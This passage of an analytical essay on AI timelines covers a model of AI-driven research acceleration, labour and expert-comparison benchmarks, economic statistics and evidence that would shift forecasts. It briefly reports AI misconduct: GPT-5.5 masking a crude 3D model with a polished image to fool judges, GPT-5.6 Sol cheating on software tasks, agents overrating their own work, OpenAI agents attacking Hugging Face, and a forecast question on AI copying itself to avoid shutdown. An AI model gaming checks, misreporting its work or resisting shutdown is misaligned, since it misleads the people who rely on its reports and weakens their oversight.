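Cunningham and colleagues cite two more figures from Anthropic. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though line counts are a poor measure of whether the code was worth writing. The second figure relates more closely to research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

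OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. In a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $50 in April 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Spending measures AI use, though, and output may grow much less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one coding tool rose twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. On OpenAI's real research tasks, its agents have become much better at hard problems but hardly more reliable. Naam thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate the agents' progress.

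AI does best on research problems with a clear score. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize a program, but they fail most complex debugging problems. Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete a whole project without producing research an expert would accept.

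Even on problems with a clear score, the easy gains may run out. In the public contest that METR used to test its expenditure horizon, people had made the training program 33 times as fast over 82 steps. The models METR tested started from a late, highly optimized version, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick only the low-hanging apples. If this comparison is right, a new AI model may bring a burst of improvements when a company first uses it, then very little until a better model arrives.

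When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its models' improvement that it could attribute to AI. METR estimated in November that the company's pace had roughly doubled. The two findings may not conflict, since a recent doubling might not yet count as sustained.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that a company could check with its own data:

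return to research × extra research per ECI point × ECI points from better software > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (the constant e) adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. Each extra point therefore has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. For example, Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

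Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' speed. If uplift grew from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, it grew by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the staff survey is accurate and that research speeds up as much as programming does.

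The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But threefold growth fits the ECI's actual rise better. Tenfold growth would by itself add 15 points a year, which is the index's entire rise, so the extra computing power that companies have been adding would have contributed nothing.

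The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Between Anthropic's two surveys, the ECI would have risen about 9 points at its usual pace. An increase in uplift from 1.25 to 4 over 9 points is about 14% per point, just under the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, so the models had improved by more than 9 points. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

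Progress can also become much faster without reaching the threshold. If the gain is 9% per point and the threshold is 15%, the loop has a strength of about 0.6. Each 1% improvement in software eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. As long as companies keep adding people and chips at the same rate, software progress would settle at about 2.5 times its pace without the loop.

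| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times as fast |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times as fast |
| 0.9 | 10 times as fast |

If the true uplift is 2 instead of 4, the same method gives a strength of 0.3. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress, a range of 1.3 to 3, includes the paces in both of the first two rows, so it is compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself. The last row shows why small changes in strength could soon matter a great deal.

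### What could hold it back

Some people think the loop is already well under way. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the leading American AI companies have begun automating large parts of their research, and that within a year or two each will effectively have a workforce of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

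Those AI workers and their experiments would all need chips to run on. Erdil thinks that if a company multiplied its research staff many times over without adding chips or data, the shortage of both would soon stop progress from accelerating. He also expects a researcher's job to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because it involves far more than writing code and interpreting results. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubled. He admits that his arguments aren't very strong, and if they fail, he thinks such an acceleration is about as likely as not.

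Some evidence points to a shortage of chips. About 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. But researchers might manage with less computing power if they had many more people, or AIs, to plan each experiment. One study tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research and reached no clear answer.

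Many software improvements also help only when a company trains on a large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals computing power multiplied by either software quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computing power, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising software quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company buys more chips. But companies may have found improvements like these because they kept buying chips, and they might look for other kinds if the supply of chips stopped growing.

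Data could be another limit, because most work is harder for a computer to check than code is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI might become much better at improving algorithms, coding and mathematics without becoming much better at other work. An AI that was very good at improving algorithms might then find a way for models to learn an unfamiliar job in a few days, and the gains would spread to other work. Otherwise, a stronger loop could bring the automated coder much closer without doing the same for general AI.

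## What evidence would justify a fast timeline?

A fast timeline puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2030 at 50% or more. Evidence about coding and AI research alone can't justify that forecast, because general AI also has to do nearly all other intellectual work.

To get from 20% to even odds, a forecaster needs observations with a combined likelihood ratio of 4. A single observation can have a ratio that high only if there would be at most a 25% chance of seeing it in a world where general AI is further away.

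The forecaster should also choose the observation in advance. Every year's AI news includes something that looks in hindsight like a sign of general AI, and sceptics can just as easily decide that a test never mattered once a model has passed it. Someone outside the AI companies should do the measuring, because companies choose which of their results to publish. The observations should also be as independent of one another as possible.

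### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this standard. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought samples of finished work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and selected 240 projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

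An AI agent gets the client's brief and the files the freelancer worked from. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

| Date | Best model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
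| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first three scores are on the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last comes from Anthropic's own comparisons, which the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) cites in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The scores amount to a rise from 6 projects to about 99 in thirteen months. Anyone who took the 2.5% as a sign that general AI was far off should count the 41.3% as evidence against that view.

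Some of the rise came from changes to the tests rather than better models. In the first tests, agents had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150. The new conditions give a fairer picture of what AI can do, but changing them partway through makes the trend look steeper than it was.

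It also matters who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and hid the flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. Anthropic's 41.3% will therefore be much better evidence once the test's developers have confirmed it with human evaluators.

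The index leaves out tutoring, customer service and other work that requires talking to a client, as well as work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. But it also leaves out back-end programming, which AI does well but evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser. So it isn't clear whether the omissions make AI look better or worse.

The human level on these projects is below 100%, because evaluators would think some of the work of a second, equally skilled freelancer was worse than the first's. The second freelancer could score anywhere between 50% and 100%, so AI may be closer to human level than 41% suggests.

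The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer, which is a problem for forecasts based on time horizons. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some design jobs that take people a long time. METR's link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI holds for software, but these results suggest that it doesn't extend to remote work in general.

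### Work that experts compare side by side

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. At the same tie rate, a second professional of equal skill would win 43%. The model was therefore already better than the experts on these tasks, in the same month that the best model completed 4% of the freelance projects.

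Employers didn't replace the people in those 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham, who write for Epoch AI, point out that each GDPval task comes with all the necessary information and nothing else. The model makes one attempt, with no client to question and no company policy to remember. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, whereas the freelance projects mostly require images, video or sound. OpenAI designed the test and sells some of the models tested.

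Newer models have little room left to improve on GDPval, so high scores on it no longer help distinguish a fast timeline from a slow one. Artificial Analysis (2026) still runs the tasks, but it compares models with one another instead of with people. In September it found a difference in efficiency, with GPT-6 Astra needing 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needing 60.

In a third project, workers judge AI's output in their own line of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports over 60,000 of these evaluations, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI has improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, success rates on ordinary tasks would climb before general AI arrived, so its arrival shouldn't be a complete surprise. A year in which those rates hardly moved would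 count against a fast timeline.

### From a task to a job

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. One research organization is a small and unusual sample of employers, but this is the best recent evidence that models can do well on benchmarks and still fall short at work.

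Reliability explains part of the gap. If an employee's month consists of ten pieces of work and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of completing the month without a failure. At 99%, the chance rises to 90%. People fail too, but they often notice and fix their mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, which is why it added the second agent.

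An employer also needs to trust what an AI reports. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

Real work is also loosely specified. The benchmark APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also reviewed, partly reproduces this by giving models two-hour tasks in banking, consulting and law, along with folders full of irrelevant files. Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the tasks in February 2026. But the instructions state exactly what to produce, and much of a manager's job is working that out.

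Hassabis thought in January that AGI would probably need models that can keep learning after training. The closest existing test of this may be ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The best model scored about 0.5% at its release in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once such models work out a game's rules, they generally need about as many moves as people do.

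That result is impressive, and anyone who thought AI couldn't learn anything unfamiliar should change their mind. But learning a game takes minutes, while a new accountant keeps improving for months, remembers in June which client complained in February, and works out which rules the office ignores. An outside group could test for this kind of learning by putting an AI in a real job for three months and comparing its improvement with that of a person who started on the same day.

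### Why economic statistics are slow to respond

Employment figures show an effect of AI mainly among young workers, if at all. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP, finds that employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has differed only modestly from employment in other jobs since ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two groups of jobs has clearly diverged. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

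Even a gap of that size barely affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 hold 7.4% of the jobs in Stanford's sample. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall amounts to about 0.3% of all jobs. AI may not have caused all of it, since interest rates also rose after ChatGPT's launch and may have discouraged companies from hiring beginners.

AI's contribution to productivity is just as hard to see. AI saved American workers 1.6% of their work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026. If workers turned every saved hour into extra output, AI added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which normally varies by more than that from year to year.

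GDP is an even worse guide. It rises when companies build data centres, whether or not the centres prove useful, and it mostly misses the benefit of free products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. That equals about 0.6% of US GDP.

The freelance market should respond sooner, because clients can switch to AI for their next project without firing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on November 10, 2026, found that demand had shifted between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work. The study also appeared a day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so it can't show what happens when AI can do two fifths of such projects.

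Because companies adopt technology slowly, statistics that show no unusual change are weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. Suppose productivity growth above 4% in 2027 has a 10% chance if general AI will arrive before the end of 2030, and a 2% chance otherwise. A forecaster who put the probability of arrival by then at 20% would raise it to 56% after seeing such growth, but would lower it only to 19% after not seeing it.

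A forecaster who cites a jump in measured productivity would first have to rule out other causes. Productivity can jump after a recession, when companies have laid off staff. It could also jump because companies had learned to use the models they already had, which would be evidence of AI's large economic effect more than of general AI.

### What would change people's minds

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for observations that might settle a different argument, about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median chance of human extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the other group's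 was 0.12%. The two figures had hardly moved towards each other.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities seemed to matter even less.

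Such evidence can still be useful for predicting dates. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed mostly about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the other group's was 2450. Faster economic growth in 2027 wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but it could help someone choose between 2030 and 2050 as the date for general AI.

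The small changes also have a mathematical cause. A person's probability today must equal the average of what they expect to believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Only a result they think unlikely can therefore change their mind a great deal. In an example from the study, someone who gives a catastrophe a 25% chance considers a reassuring result 20% likely. That result would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%, so the weighted average is still 25%.

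LEAP's forecasts suggest that longer software tasks alone wouldn't change its experts' timelines much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, two years later than the superforecasters' and seven years earlier than the public's. Their date for general AI was 2050, so they evidently think most of the difficulty remains after AI can do eight-hour tasks. If AI can do them in 2027, the experts could move their date for general AI three years earlier, to 2047, and still leave a twenty-year gap. To learn what would shorten that gap, we would have to ask them what they think is missing. The Institute's survey asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, and anyone who publishes a date could usefully answer the same question.

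### What to look for by the end of 2027

The table shows how likely each observation would be if general AI arrives before the end of 2030 (the fast view) and if it arrives later or never (the slow view). The probabilities are rough judgments.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Fast view | Slow view | Ratio if it happens (author's judgment) | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does as well as new employees in three-month trials of ten different office jobs | 40% | 4% | 10 | 0.63 |
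| AI improves at an unfamiliar job over three months as fast as a person does | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| US productivity grows by more than 4% in a year, with no recession just before | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.92 |
| AI completes 95% of loosely specified projects that take people a week | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Outside auditors find that AI has tripled the pace of progress at a leading company | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.50 |
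| Human judges pass over 80% of an AI's projects on the Remote Labor Index | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| A chatbot reaches 2 billion weekly users | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| The ECI rises by less than 8 points during 2027, though companies keep adding chips | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 1.19 |

The job trials would be the strongest single reason to adopt a fast timeline, since they would move a forecaster who started at 20% to 71%. Three of the rows overlap, because an AI that keeps up with new employees for three months must also be fairly reliable and able to learn. A forecaster therefore shouldn't multiply the ratios in those rows.

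The Remote Labor Index can provide stronger evidence against a fast timeline than for one. If the log-odds of its top score rise as much in the next thirteen months as they did in the last thirteen, the score will reach about 95%. Someone who expects a slow timeline could accept that result and still think that completing projects is the easy part of a job. But if the score stalls below 80%, a forecaster who had given general AI a 50% chance of arriving before the end of 2030 should lower that to 20%.

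Other results should also lengthen a fast timeline. OpenAI's agents might keep improving on hard research tasks while remaining unreliable on 15-minute tasks, as they did in 2026. METR might repeat its estimate of Anthropic's progress with better data and find that the company is back at its old pace. Either result would fit poorly with a forecast that depends on AI taking over research in 2027. If no result in 2027 could weaken someone's belief in a fast timeline, that belief isn't based on evidence about AI.

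Someone who expects a slow timeline should also expect to be surprised sometimes. If they would dismiss an AI's successful three-month trial in ten jobs, they should say now what else it would have to do to change their mind.

### When progress stops for other reasons

A technical forecast can be right about what it would take to build general AI and wrong about the date. If general AI needs T more years of progress at today's pace, and s years from now the pace falls to a fraction f of what it was, then

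years until arrival = s + (T − s) / f

Suppose general AI needs three more years of progress from the end of 2026.

| What happens | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Nothing slows progress | End of 2029 |
| Every company stops for six months | Mid-2030 |
| The pace halves from the start of 2028 | End of 2031 |
| The pace falls to a quarter from the start of 2028 | End of 2035 |

The pauses of 2026 were shorter than any of these, and they affected one company at a time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause with no end date, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Epoch AI still tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. A pause by one company also gives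 its rivals time to catch up, so it may not delay general AI at all.

Governments can delay a model's release more easily than its creation. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 while the Center for AI Safety was testing it, and later lifted the restrictions. Such restrictions could postpone LEAP's milestone, which requires a product on sale, but not Altman's. They also delay the outside tests from which everyone else would learn how capable the system is.

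Shortages of chips or electricity would slow research itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that better software adds about 7 of the 15 points the ECI gains each year, so growth in computing power must supply most of the rest. If companies could get no more chips or power after 2027, progress would fall to about half its present pace, as in the third row of the table. It could fall further, because researchers need chips to test new software. Computing power is unlikely to stop growing entirely, but data centres have to wait for grid connections, and new chip factories take years to build.

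Delays like these also make it harder to judge forecasters afterwards. If general AI hasn't arrived by 2031, people with fast timelines may blame regulation or a shortage of power, and some of them may be right. Others could check that explanation if the forecasters said now how much computing power they expect companies to have each year, and how long a pause would have to last before they changed their date.
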